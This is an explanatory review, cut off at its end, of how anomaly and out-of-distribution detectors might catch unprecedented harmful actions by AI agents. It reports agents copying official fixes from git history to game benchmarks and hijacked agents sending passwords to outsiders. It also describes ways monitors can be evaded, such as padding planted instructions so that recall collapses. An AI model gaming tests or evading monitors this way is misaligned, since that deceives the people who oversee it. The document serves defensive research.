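# Detecting Unprecedented Dangerous Behavior by AI Agents

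## What it means to detect an unprecedented harmful action

An AI agent is a computer system that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running commands, sending mail or browsing the web. A language model chooses the actions and a surrounding program executes them. Agents sometimes cause harm by deleting data, exposing passwords or getting around restrictions that block their task. Organizations that run agents therefore use monitors, which check an agent's actions and raise an alert when something looks wrong. Most monitors search for kinds of misbehavior that have already been described, so they can miss an action that does damage in a new way. To catch such actions, several research groups have built detectors that compare an agent's behavior with examples of accepted behavior.

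### Agents, tool calls and traces

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to find out why a calendar program crashes on 29 February and to fix it. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how OpenAI's coding agent Codex handles such a request. The agent sends the request to the language model, along with instructions and a list of available tools. The model replies with either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as running a command and reporting the output. The agent executes the call, appends the output to the text the model has already received, and queries the model again. The loop continues until the model stops requesting tool calls.

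For the calendar program, the model might ask to run the tests and find that one fails. It then opens the file named in the failing test, changes a line, runs the tests again and tells the programmer that the bug is gone. This takes four tool calls, while a harder request can take hundreds.

The trace is the ordered record of these calls. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) represents each step of a trace as a triple (a, u, o), where a is the tool's name, u its inputs and o its result. In the second step of the example, a is the command-line tool, u is the command that opens the calendar file, and o is the text of the file. Some traces also contain the model's written reasoning. Codex stores a readable summary and an encrypted version of this reasoning next to the tool calls.

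Monitors read traces because an agent does its damage through its tools, regardless of what its final message says. The bug report in the example could contain a planted line telling the agent to send the company's passwords to an outside address. If the agent obeys, it is a hijacked agent, meaning one that pursues an attacker's goal because of instructions in the material it reads. It may still fix the bug and report success, but the trace will contain the call that sent the passwords.

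### Two ways to monitor

Network security has long had two approaches to this problem. *Open-World Network Intrusion Detection*, a chapter on machine learning in that field, distinguishes misuse detection from anomaly detection. Misuse detection matches traffic to the signatures of known attacks, while anomaly detection compares it with a baseline of benign traffic.

For agents, the counterpart of a signature is a written rule or an instruction to a judge, a language model that reads a trace and decides whether the agent did something wrong. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) gives an example of what such a judge can miss. SWE-bench is a test that asks agents to fix known bugs in real software. Some agents ran "git log", which lists a project's past changes, found the official fix and copied it. When the researchers showed one of these commands to Claude Opus 4.6, it described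 the command as "a routine investigation step". It recognized the problem only after they gave it the report that described the exploit. They argue that nobody can count on a judge to catch a kind of misbehavior that its instructions leave out. They do not predict that judges will always be unreliable, and this example is a single case with a single judge.

The other approach learns what is normal from a reference set of examples of accepted behavior, so it needs no description of misbehavior. The detector in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), for instance, compares each step of a run with a reference built from successful runs alone. Given a few thousand ordinary bug fixes, such a detector could flag an agent that sends a file to an unfamiliar server, even without a rule about servers. It could just as easily flag an agent that tries a new debugging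 tool. Unlike a rule, which someone wrote because they thought an action was harmful, a flag from this detector shows only that the action differs from the reference set.

### Names for the task

Researchers inconsistently use several names for finding cases unlike those they started with. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) clarifies the terms for image recognition, where most of the methods come from.

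Novelty detection means flagging cases that fall outside every category in the training data. It gives a yes-or-no answer and does not have to tell the known categories apart. Many papers treat "anomaly detection" as the same thing, but Yang and colleagues say that people who look for anomalies tend to assume error, fraud or malice, while people who look for novelties want to learn from them. The second attitude suits agents better, since most new behavior is presumably harmless.

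Open-set recognition is more demanding because the system must both sort cases correctly into the classes it knows and reject cases that belong to none of them. For agents, such a system would label traces as ordinary work, data theft or sabotage and set aside any trace that fits no label. Its characteristic danger, called open-space risk, is that it will give a known label to a case far from every training example.

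Out-of-distribution detection means flagging cases that come from a different distribution than the training data, usually without making the system worse at classifying familiar ones. In most classification tasks, this is the same problem as open-set recognition. Yang and colleagues found that the two fields differed mainly in their research conventions. Researchers in open-set recognition split one dataset into known and unknown classes and avoided extra training data, while those in out-of-distribution detection took unknown cases from other datasets and allowed a wider range of methods. In a follow-up survey, *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era*, Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024) judged that the boundary had "effectively disappeared" for systems that combine images and text. For agents, the choice of label matters less than whether the detector's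 builders used any examples of harm, which neither label specifies.

"Different distribution" is ambiguous. A distribution shift is any change between the data a detector was built on and the data it receives in use, and *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) separates two kinds. In a covariate shift, the inputs look different but their meaning stays the same, as when a system trained on pictures of dogs on grass is shown a dog in a raincoat. In a semantic shift, the input is of a new kind, as when a system trained only on dogs and cats is shown a fox. A coding agent that fixes the usual bugs in an unfamiliar programming language produces a covariate shift, while an agent that starts to copy passwords produces a semantic shift. A useful detector flags the copying and ignores the unfamiliar language, although both depart from the reference set.

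### New to whom?

An action can be new to the detector, new to the organization that runs the agent, or new to everyone. Papers often use "novel" without specifying which sense applies.

An action is new to a detector when nothing like it was in the data or rules used to build the detector. Experimenters can create this situation by holding back a category. Yang and colleagues describe the standard exercise with images of handwritten digits, in which the system learns six of the ten digits and then has to recognize the other four as new. Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026) do something similar with coding agents in *StepShield*, a benchmark with 9,429 traces and six categories of violation, from data theft to hidden back doors, all based on a catalog of 127 incident patterns. They set aside 216 traces, generated from templates not used in training or in writing detection patterns, and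 take results on these to reflect performance on "novel violation patterns". These patterns are new to the detectors, but the researchers had already cataloged the incidents and put them into the same six categories as the rest.

An action is new to an organization when the organization's tests and monitors did not account for it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes "novel failures" of this kind, which appeared during limited internal use of a model for very long tasks. OpenAI's existing evaluations had not captured these failures, and the company paused access while it built new evaluations. The failures were new relative to OpenAI's own evaluations, but another company or a security researcher may have seen the same kind before.

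Actions new to everyone are the hardest to document. Zhong and colleagues found a near example in Commit0, a benchmark in which agents rewrite code that has been removed from a software project. The original code was still in the project's history, and some agents copied it from there. After the maintainers removed the history, the score of one model, MiniMax-M2.5, fell from 50.0% to 18.8%. Nobody had reported this flaw before, but agents had already used the same trick on SWE-bench, so the kind of action was not new.

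Nearly all experiments test only novelty to the detector, because measuring the share of harmful actions it catches requires someone to know about those actions and label them in the test data. Even this limited test is uncommon for agents. Abbasi and colleagues examined eleven evaluations of trace detectors, though they say their search may have missed some. Eight tested detectors on data that differed in some way from the data used to build them, most often by including new tasks. Their table lists only one evaluation, of a detector called Skynet, as a test on unseen types of anomaly. Another, of Trajectory Guard, used anomalies from outside sources.

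A detector probably scores better on a held-back category than it would on an action that is new to everyone. The researchers knew the category when they chose which features of behavior to record, and the held-back traces often come from the same generator as the other traces, with the same tools and style.

### Catching the first case, or finding it later

The task also depends on when detection happens. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, built detectors for two settings. In the "online" setting, a detector learns only from trusted examples and then scores new inputs, which corresponds to catching bad behavior the first time it arises. In the "offline" setting, the detector also receives the unlabeled test data before scoring it. This corresponds to searching an archive for bad behavior and using the results to make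 it rarer.

The archive helps because a detector can compare cases with one another. If fifty traces depart from the reference set in the same direction, the detector can pick out that direction even though no one has said what it means, which it couldn't do from a single trace. In Johnston and colleagues' experiments, the offline detectors did modestly better on average, as the researchers had expected.

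*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a retrospective search of ChatGPT conversations at OpenAI. Language models looked for users whose mood had worsened and assessed whether the assistant had caused it, without a list of failures to look for. Conversations with worsening mood were about twice as likely to contain a breach of OpenAI's rules for model behavior. The search covered conversations, not agents' traces. Because the method depends on a user's reaction, it finds a problem only after someone has felt the effect.

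Retrospective detection can help stop a harmful action from being repeated, but it cannot prevent the first instance, which may be the one that erases a database. Most published figures for agents concern whole sessions, and Abbasi and colleagues state that recall in their study counts hijacked sessions identified afterwards, not actions prevented. Running a monitor live does not by itself solve this, because the alerts may be badly timed. Felicia and colleagues measured how often, among the violations a detector flagged, the alert came at the first harmful step or within three steps of it. A set of 847 written rules flagged 86% of the harmful traces, but only 23% of those alerts were timely, about what random timing would give. More than three quarters of the alerts came earlier, while the agent was still doing legitimate work.

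### Counting hits and false alarms

The measures in this field are calculated from four counts. In an invented example, 40 of 200 finished sessions are harmful, and a detector flags 48 of the 200.

| | Harmful sessions | Harmless sessions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 32 | 16 | 48 |
| No alert | 8 | 144 | 152 |
| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

Recall is the share of harmful cases that the detector flags, here 32 of 40, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, 16 of 160, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful, 32 of 48, or 67%. The base rate is the share of all cases that are harmful, here 20%. Precision falls as the base rate falls.

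The detector raises an alert when a score reaches a chosen threshold. Suppose a lower threshold catches 38 of the 40 harmful sessions but also flags 60 harmless ones. Recall rises to 95%, the false-positive rate rises to 37.5%, and precision drops to 39%. Lowering the threshold raised recall without changing the detector, so a recall figure means little without the false-positive rate at the same threshold.

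AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes a detector's performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that a random harmful session gets a higher score than a random harmless one. The 40 harmful and 160 harmless sessions form 6,400 pairs, and if the harmful session has the higher score in 5,760 of them, the AUROC is 0.90. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. An operator cannot determine from AUROC alone where to put the threshold or how many alerts to expect.

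Papers on image recognition often reverse the convention. Yang and colleagues describe a score for how normal a case looks and count normal cases as positives, so their false positives are anomalies that the detector missed.

### The parts of a detector

A detector that works from accepted behavior needs a reference set, and someone has to choose what it includes. Even successful runs, a natural choice, can contain the behavior the detector should catch. On SWE-bench, an agent that copied the official fix would pass the tests, so its trace would count as a success. A detector that learned from many such traces would treat copying as normal.

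The representation is the set of behavioral features that the detector reads. One detector that Abbasi and colleagues tested uses counts of how often an agent calls each tool, along with general features such as the length of the trace. Such a detector cannot distinguish opening a calendar file from opening a file of passwords if both go through the command line and return text of similar length. Other detectors read the full text of each step, and those of Johnston and colleagues read the model's internal activity.

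The score measures how far a case's representation lies from the reference set. The operator then has to set a threshold, which is awkward without examples of the harm in question. Abbasi and colleagues set their main threshold to flag 80% of the attacks in the training data. Without known attacks, an operator can only set the threshold using ordinary sessions, for example by accepting alerts on 1% of them. This fixes the expected number of false alarms but leaves recall unknown.

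Zhong and colleagues deliberately leave the judgment of harm to people. Their tool picks out distinctive actions but is not designed to identify which are misbehavior. The difficult cases are hard negatives, harmless actions that look like harmful ones. An agent that uploads a file to a new server may be stealing it, or may be making a backup that the programmer asked for. The two tool calls can be identical and receive identical scores, so a reviewer needs to know what the programmer asked for to tell them apart.

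## How detectors measure distance from normal behavior

A scoring rule turns a detector's representation of a session into a single number. Most rules start from a feature vector, a list of numbers describing the session, such as how many files a coding agent opened and how many commands it ran. The common rules come from statistics and image recognition, so most of the evidence about them is about images rather than agents. Each rule relies on an assumption about what ordinary cases look like, and it misses harmful cases that fit the assumption.

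### Mahalanobis distance

The Mahalanobis distance, which the statistician P. C. Mahalanobis introduced in 1936, can measure how far a session is from the average session while accounting for how features vary together. For example, an agent that opens many files usually runs many commands too, so a session with a lot of both is less surprising than one with many files and hardly any commands. Straight-line distance ignores this relationship.

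The detector computes two things from the reference set: the average vector μ, and the covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each feature varies and how closely each pair of features moves together. It then scores a new session x as

D(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

The inverse matrix Σ⁻¹ shrinks differences in directions where ordinary sessions vary a lot and enlarges them where ordinary sessions vary little.

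Suppose the two features are files opened and commands run. Both are on a standardized scale, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The formula becomes

D(x₁, x₂) = √[(x₁² − 1.6x₁x₂ + x₂²) / 0.36]

A session at (2, 2), with many files and many commands, scores √(1.6/0.36), or about 2.1. A session at (2, −2), with many files and few commands, scores √(14.4/0.36), or about 6.3. Both are the same straight-line distance from the average, 2.8. If ordinary sessions follow a two-dimensional normal distribution, about 11% of them score above 2.1 and about two in a billion score above 6.3. A threshold of 3.0 would flag roughly 1% of ordinary sessions.

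Now suppose an agent mails the company's passwords to an outsider during a session with an average number of files and commands. The session is at (0, 0) and gets the lowest possible score, 0, so any threshold that flags it also flags every other session. A third feature, such as the number of unfamiliar mail addresses, might reveal the theft, but only if someone had thought to record it.

Mahalanobis distance assumes that ordinary cases form a single cluster around their average. In image recognition, it is usually computed on a vector of a neural network's internal features. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) reports that the score tends to follow the length of this vector, so unfamiliar images with short vectors pass as ordinary. Scaling the vectors to the same length first made these images detectable and brought the features closer to the normal distribution that the method assumes.

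### Local outlier factor

An agent's reference set often mixes several kinds of work, which form separate clusters of different widths. The local outlier factor, a method from 2000, handles this by comparing a session with its nearest neighbors instead of the overall average.

For each session, the detector finds the k nearest sessions in the reference set and calculates a local density, which is 1 divided by the average distance to those neighbors. To keep near-duplicates from producing extreme values, it never counts a neighbor as closer than that neighbor's own distance to its k-th nearest neighbor. The score is

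LOF = average local density of the neighbors / local density of the session

A score near 1 means that the session is about as close to its neighbors as they are to theirs, and a much higher score means that it is much farther away.

Suppose quick bug fixes took 10, 11, 12 and 13 tool calls, while large rewrites took 100, 120, 140 and 160. Using two nearest neighbors (k = 2), a new session of 18 calls has a local outlier factor of about 3.7, because it lies 5 calls from a tightly packed group. A session of 180 calls lies 20 calls from its nearest neighbor but scores only 1.3, because neighboring rewrites are also 20 calls apart. A session of 71 calls, about the average of the eight reference sessions, would have a Mahalanobis distance near 0 even though it resembles none of them. Its local outlier factor is about 1.5.

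With nearest-neighbor distance, the operator has to choose k, the number of neighbors to compare against, and trust that nearby vectors represent similar behavior. If k is small, a few copied bug fixes in the reference set are enough to make another look normal, because it will have close neighbors.

### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses a vector of n features into a smaller number d and then tries to rebuild the original. The detector trains it on ordinary cases and uses the rebuilding error as the score:

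error = (1/n) Σⱼ (xⱼ − x̂ⱼ)²

where x̂ is the rebuilt vector. The assumption is that the network will rebuild unusual cases badly because it never practiced on them. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, proved that this can fail completely.

The example with files and commands shows why. The best linear autoencoder that compresses the two numbers into one keeps the position along the diagonal, where most of the variation lies. It rebuilds (2, 2) perfectly, but it rebuilds (2, −2) as (0, 0), an error of 4. It also rebuilds (50, 50) perfectly, although that session has a Mahalanobis distance of about 53 and would come from an agent wildly out of control.

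Bouman and Heskes' proof covers all linear autoencoders. Such a network reproduces every point on a d-dimensional plane exactly, and the plane extends forever, so there are anomalies at any distance from the normal data with zero reconstruction error. They also constructed a simple dataset on which a nonlinear network behaves the same way, and observed similar behavior in small nonlinear networks trained on synthetic data. An attacker who knew the network could search for such points.

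*When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes networks that preserve too much, and so rebuild anomalies well and may miss them, from networks that preserve too little, and so rebuild ordinary cases poorly and raise false alarms. The paper illustrates the first fault with handwritten digits. If 4, 5 and 7 are normal, a network can learn to rebuild a whole region that spans the three shapes. A handwritten 1 may fall inside this region, and the network then rebuilds it well without having seen one. Training penalizes only mistakes on normal examples, so it doesn't stop the region from growing.

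### Likelihood under a density model

A density model estimates p(x), how tightly ordinary cases are packed around each point x. The detector raises an alert when p(x) falls below a cutoff, which the operator might set so that 95% of ordinary cases have densities above it. If the model is a normal distribution, the detector ranks sessions exactly as the Mahalanobis distance does. Neural density models can also represent ordinary cases that form several clusters or curved shapes, and researchers hoped this would make them good at recognizing unfamiliar data.

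Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that density models can assign higher likelihood to unfamiliar kinds of images than to the kind they were trained on. They trained a density model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of subjects such as dogs, horses and trucks, and then tested it on new CIFAR-10 photographs and pictures of house numbers. The photographs averaged 3.46 bits per dimension and the house numbers 2.39, where a lower figure means a higher likelihood. Over the 3,072 values in an image, the difference is about 3,300 bits in favor of the house numbers. A model trained on clothing likewise assigned higher likelihood to handwritten digits, and two other types of density model showed the same failure. However, a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to the CIFAR-10 photographs.

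For one restricted class of models, Nalisnick and colleagues traced the effect to the averages and variances of the two datasets and to the curvature of the model. Much like the password theft at (0, 0), the house numbers differed in kind from the training data but fell where the density was high.

One proposed remedy, the typicality test, flags cases whose density is either unusually high or unusually low. In a standard normal distribution with many features, the density is highest at the center, but nearly all cases lie about √D away from it, where D is the number of features. A case at the center is therefore atypical despite its high density.

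### Why a perfect density model can still fail

Many researchers blamed the image results on inaccurate models. In *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, Le Lan and Dinh (2020) showed that the difficulty would remain even if the model were exactly right, because density depends on the units chosen to describe the data.

Suppose the lengths of ordinary sessions follow an exponential distribution with an average of 10 minutes, so that p(x) = 0.1e^(−x/10). The density is about 0.09 at one minute and 0.00025 at one hour, which makes the hour-long session look about 365 times less normal. Now pass each length through its own cumulative distribution function, F(x) = 1 − e^(−x/10), which replaces the length with the share of sessions that are shorter. One minute becomes 0.095 and one hour becomes 0.9975. No information disappears, because anyone can convert the shares back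 to minutes. The density of the new variable z = F(x) is the old density divided by the slope of F, and the slope of a cumulative distribution function is the density itself:

p(z) = p(x) / F′(x) = p(x) / p(x) = 1

Every session now has the same density, so the model can't rank them. The typicality test also fails, since every session has the average density. An operator could still pick out values close to 1, but only after deciding that long sessions are suspicious, which can't be inferred from the density.

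The same construction works with many features. Le Lan and Dinh also proved that a suitable change of variables can give the points almost any ranking, including the reverse of the original. With two or more features, a change of variables can swap the densities of a normal point and an anomalous one even if the data must keep a standard Gaussian distribution.

Le Lan and Dinh argue that the default variables also result from arbitrary choices, such as how a camera records color, so the problem can arise without contrived variables that nobody would choose on purpose. They built an image of nearly black pixels with a few white ones. A person would pick out the white pixels, but the density methods flagged a particular dark gray instead. The white pixels had about the same density as the black ones because the white pixels were packed into a narrower range of shades.

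Le Lan and Dinh prove their results for continuous features. They point out that the choice of categories has a similar effect for discrete features, such as tool names and commands. For instance, reading a password file is a rare action if the log lists each command separately, but a common one if it lists only tool names.

A paper from the same period disagreed. It attributed the image results to errors in the models, on the assumption that normal and anomalous data never overlap. Le Lan and Dinh reply that even slight noise would make the two overlap, at least a little. For agents, overlap seems hard to avoid, because a theft and a requested backup can consist of the same tool call.

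### Rejection by an open-set classifier

An open-set classifier usually starts from a neural network trained on labeled examples of the known classes, such as ordinary work, data theft and sabotage. For each session, the network produces a raw score for each class, called a logit, and converts the logits z into probabilities with the softmax formula:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σ_c exp(z_c)

The simplest rule rejects a session as unknown if its highest class probability is below a threshold. Logits of 2.0, 1.8 and 1.7 give a highest probability of 39%, so the rule would reject the session at a threshold of 70%.

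This rule assumes that the network won't give any class a high probability in an unfamiliar case. But the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. A session with logits of 9, 2 and 1 gets a 99.9% probability of being ordinary work, and so does a session with logits of −5, −12 and −13, even though no class scored well in the second. A threshold on the largest logit would separate these two sessions.

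Other methods add a measure of distance. OpenMax, from 2016, finds the center of each known class and models how far the training examples lie from it. It uses this model to move probability from the known classes to an extra class called "unknown". Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025), in *GHOST*, instead record the average μ and the standard deviation σ of every feature in each class. They add up a new case's deviations from the class that the network picked,

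s = Σ_d |x_d − μ_d| / σ_d

and divide that class's logit by s, so that a case far from its supposed class gets a low score. The sum treats each feature separately. In the example with files and commands, (2, 2) and (2, −2) would both have s = 4, although only the second breaks the usual pattern.

### Open-space risk

Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, explained in 2013 why ordinary classifiers need such corrections. A linear classifier that separates dogs from birds and frogs divides the whole space of possible images with a flat boundary. Everything on one side becomes a dog, including a raccoon that resembles no dog in the training set. They measured this danger with a ratio:

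R_O(f) = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_S f(x) dx

Here f(x) is 1 wherever the classifier assigns the label and 0 elsewhere. S is a large ball that contains all the positive training examples, and O is the part of the labeled region inside the ball that lies far from those examples. If the label "ordinary work" covers a volume of 100 and 5 of that is near known examples, the open-space risk is 0.95.

A classifier can reduce open-space risk to zero by accepting almost nothing, so Scheirer and colleagues minimized a weighted sum of that risk and the error on known examples. Their method adds a second flat boundary parallel to the first, so the label covers a slab instead of half of the space.

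They describe the formula as one of several possibilities. It counts volume because the designer has no information about where unknown cases will appear. Shrinking the region that an agent's monitor accepts therefore rejects unfamiliar harmless work along with unfamiliar harm. The ratio also ignores harm close to the known examples, so a detector with no open-space risk could still accept the password theft at (0, 0).

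### What recent image benchmarks show

The methods that do well on recent image benchmarks use the features or logits of a trained classifier rather than estimating the density of raw pixels. Rabinowitz and colleagues compared their method mainly with NNGuide, which then led the ImageNet ranking of OpenOOD, a public collection of such benchmarks. NNGuide multiplies the classifier's confidence by the case's similarity to a sample of training images. Their method outperformed NNGuide by a statistically significant margin with several networks and four sets of unknown images. The method in *Mahalanobis++* outperformed nearest-neighbor distance and cosine similarity in every case tested.

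More complex detectors have not reliably performed better. Rabinowitz and colleagues cite a large 2024 evaluation in which OpenMax and a related method did worse than some simple baselines, and they describe thresholds on the highest probability or the largest logit as good baselines. They also found that as they tightened the threshold to reject more unknown images, the share of correctly recognized images fell much further in some classes than in others, a difference that averages hide. An agent's monitor could similarly work well for bug fixes but reject most database work.

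These benchmarks test methods on unknown images that researchers chose from other collections. A high score shows that a method can separate those images from familiar ones, but it is little evidence that the method can detect unknown cases that resemble familiar ones more closely.

### When detection can be learned at all

Fang, Li and colleagues, in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked whether any algorithm could avoid these failures if it had enough normal examples. They call a pairing of normal data with unfamiliar data a domain. An algorithm A succeeds on a set of domains if

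E[R_D(A(S)) − inf_h R_D(h)] ≤ ε(n)

for every domain D in the set. S is a sample of n normal examples, A(S) is the detector that the algorithm builds from it, and R_D is the detector's expected error. The term inf_h R_D(h) is the lowest error that any allowed detector can reach. The bound ε(n) must shrink to zero as n grows, and it must be the same for all the domains.

If the set includes every possible domain, no algorithm succeeds, because accepted and dangerous behavior can overlap. Suppose a theft and a requested backup produce the same feature vector. The best detector lets sessions with this vector pass if 10% of them are thefts and flags them if 90% are. The reference set contains only accepted behavior and looks the same in both cases, so no algorithm can learn from it which detector to build. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024),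 an extended version of this work, proves similar results for AUROC, so ranking the sessions without choosing a threshold does not avoid the problem.

Detection can still fail without overlap, because any finite reference set leaves gaps, and a gap could contain harmful sessions or ordinary ones that nobody has recorded yet. For standard neural networks, Fang and colleagues proved that detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Traces of limited length meet this condition, but there are so many possible traces that the guarantee has little practical value. Fang and colleagues conclude that no single algorithm will work everywhere and that different settings need different ones.

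### Restricting the domain

The standard reply to these theorems is that real data do not include every conceivable domain. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) works out which restrictions on the domains help, and distinguishes uniform from non-uniform guarantees. With a uniform guarantee, the operator knows in advance how many examples are enough for any domain in the set. With a non-uniform guarantee, the algorithm eventually collects enough examples, but the number depends on the domain and has no fixed limit.

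| What the operator assumes | Non-uniform guarantee | Uniform guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Normal and unfamiliar data do not overlap | No | No |
| A gap wider than a known distance τ separates them | Yes | Yes, if the normal region has a limited size |
| No overlap, and the density of either the normal or the unfamiliar data changes smoothly | Yes | Yes, if the normal region has a limited size |
| No overlap, and the normal region is convex | No, with two or more features | No |
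| No overlap, the normal region is convex, and the normal data have a density | Yes | No |

The result in the first row disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. The second leads to a simple detector that accepts any session within τ of some reference session and flags all others. If the assumption holds, this detector never accepts a harmful session. It raises many false alarms at first, but fewer as the reference set grows. Garov and Chaudhuri think existing methods may work in practice because real data and benchmarks happen to satisfy conditions like these.

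For agents, each assumption is a claim about harm that nobody has seen. A gap of τ requires every harmful session to differ visibly from every ordinary one, but the theft that looks like a backup does not. An operator can't check the gap without harmful examples, and examples of known harm don't show how close an unknown kind might come to ordinary behavior. Convexity means that any blend of two ordinary sessions is also ordinary. Suppose one ordinary session reads a password file four times and sends no emails, while another sends four emails and never reads the file. The session halfway between them reads the file twice and sends two emails, which could be a theft.

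### Training with sample outliers

Detector builders can also add unusual cases to the training data, a technique often called outlier exposure. They can take these cases from another dataset or make them by altering ordinary ones. The detector then learns a boundary between ordinary and unusual cases instead of inferring one from ordinary cases alone.

Yamaç and colleagues do this for autoencoders. They add a disturbance to a normal example s to make an altered version s̃, and the network produces a reconstruction ŝ from s̃. The training penalty is

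d(ŝ, s) + max(0, αδ − d(ŝ, s̃))

where d measures distance, δ is the size of the disturbance and α is a chosen constant. The first term pulls the reconstruction toward the normal example, and the second pushes it away from the altered one. The network thus learns to remove the disturbance instead of copying it, which leaves a large reconstruction error as a signal. The method improved detection on standard benchmarks and on kinds of image damage that were absent from training.

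The mathematical guarantee, however, applies only near the disturbances that the builders sampled. Suppose a detector is trained on ordinary traces with inserted calls that send files to unknown servers. It should react to similar calls, but it would not be guaranteed to detect an agent that switches off its own logging. An earlier method that trained autoencoders on artificial anomalies did well on benchmarks, though Bouman and Heskes caution that its developers had not measured how much of the gain came from fixing the reconstruction problem.

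Le Lan and Dinh consider a related approach that scores a case by the ratio p(x)/q(x), where p is the density of normal data and q is a guess at the density of anomalies. A change of units alters both densities by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same and the problem with session lengths disappears. Depending on the guess, the ratio can also make the average session look suspicious. In the example with files and commands, the normal density is 0.27 at (0, 0) and 0.03 at (2, 2). If the operator guesses that q is 1 at the average and 0.01 at (2, 2), the ratios are 0.27 and about 3, and the average session is more suspicious because its ratio is lower.

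If harm occurs somewhere other than where the operator guessed, the detector flags the wrong sessions. Le Lan and Dinh cite a proof that no test is guaranteed to beat chance when the distribution of anomalies is unspecified. An operator facing unknown harm still has to specify that distribution, q, so recall on the sample outliers measures only how well the detector catches what the operator had already imagined.

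## Detectors that read the record of an agent's actions

A detector can score an action only on the features it receives, so a harmful action that leaves those features unchanged gets an ordinary score. Detectors for agents have used representations ranging from a count of tools to the full text of every call. They have high recall in published tests, but most of the test cases are familiar kinds of faults or attacks.

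### Six ways to represent a trace

Abbasi and colleagues compared five representations, none of them graphs, on AgentDrift, a benchmark of 12,536 synthetic traces from email, banking, web, coding and medical agents. They trained their detectors on labeled examples of hijacked agents, so the scores below measure how much each representation reveals about known attacks.

| Representation | What it keeps | What it discards | AUROC |
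|---|---|---|---|
| Tool counts | Which tools the agent called, and how often | Order, inputs and results | 0.777 |
| Ten summary features | Length of the trace, repeated calls, number of inputs, length of results | Tool names, order and content | 0.830 |
| Call sequence, with the summary features | Order of the tool names | Content of inputs and results | 0.936 |
| Step embeddings | Approximate meaning of each step, in order | Exact wording | 0.998 |
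| Full text, as word frequencies | Words and pairs of adjacent words | Order over longer stretches | 0.999 |
| Dependency graph | Which calls follow or feed one another | Anything the builder leaves out of the nodes | Not tested |

The scores for step embeddings and full text are misleadingly high because each category of trace in AgentDrift came from its own template. The word "2026" appears in 74% of the ordinary training traces and 5% of the hijacked ones, so a detector that reads text can separate the two without learning anything about hijacking.

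The summary features have a different weakness. The most influential feature was the average length of the tools' results, which an attacker can change by planting text in a result. When Abbasi and colleagues added 1,200 characters to each planted instruction, recall fell from 77% to 3% for a detector that combined tool counts with summary features, and from 68% to zero for the sequence detector. The researchers did not check whether the longer instructions would still have hijacked an agent.

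### One trace in three encodings

An example adapted from *Enforcing Benign Trajectories* (Dang, 2026) shows what gets lost. A customer-service agent with three tools reads a ticket that opens with an order number and the customer's address, writes a summary containing the order number, and then emails the customer.

The table shows this trace and three altered versions, each encoded as tool counts, a call sequence and the data-flow links of a graph. The links follow a rule from *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026). The rule connects two calls if the later call's inputs contain either the first 50 characters of the earlier call's result or any of that result's first five words that is longer than four characters.

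| Version of the trace | Tool counts (read, write, send) | Call sequence | Data-flow links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1, 1, 1 | read, write, send | read–write, read–send |
| Email goes out before the summary | 1, 1, 1 | read, send, write | read–write, read–send |
| Email goes to an outsider | 1, 1, 1 | read, write, send | read–write |
| Email includes the customer's card number | 1, 1, 1 | read, write, send | read–write, read–send |

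Tool counts cannot distinguish any of the four. The sequence reveals the early email, and the missing link reveals the outsider, although an attacker could restore the link by having the agent quote the order number. The stolen card number changes none of the three encodings, so a detector would have to read the email's text to catch it.

*Agent-Sentry* (2026) describes a more detailed record of data flow, which shows whether each input came from the user's prompt or a tool's result, and whether that result came from a trusted source. This would reveal an address that appears in neither the prompt nor any tool's result. It would help less if the attacker had planted the address in the ticket, because the customer's real address also comes from the ticket.

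### What text and links add

Zavrak measured how much text helps detection on RAS-Eval, a benchmark in which attackers alter the inputs or results of tool calls. One graph network received only tool names, the lengths of results and a numerical code for the inputs. It reached an AUROC of 0.64 on tasks absent from training. It reached 0.89 when given embeddings of the inputs and results instead.

The links between calls added little. The best graph network scored 0.917, and a network that ignored the links scored 0.896. Decision-tree models that also ignored the links scored 0.975. All these detectors learned from labeled attacks. The attacks targeted a single language model, whereas the harmless sessions came from eight, so some of the difference in text between the attacks and the harmless sessions may reflect how the models write.

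The tree models take one pooled vector per session, a format that failed in Advani (2026), *Trajectory Guard*. Advani averaged the embeddings of all the steps in a trace and passed the average to three standard novelty detectors. The best detector had an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall, with a maximum of 1) of 0.69. If one step in ten is wrong, averaging shrinks its deviation to a tenth, and the trace still looks ordinary.

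Labels probably explain most of the disagreement. Zavrak's models had labels, so they could learn which small movements accompany an attack, but Advani's had none. Nobody has labels for an unprecedented action, so Advani's result is more relevant here.

### Rules drawn from normal runs

Two systems, TraceAegis and Praetor, build their rules entirely from normal runs, without real or made-up examples of harm.

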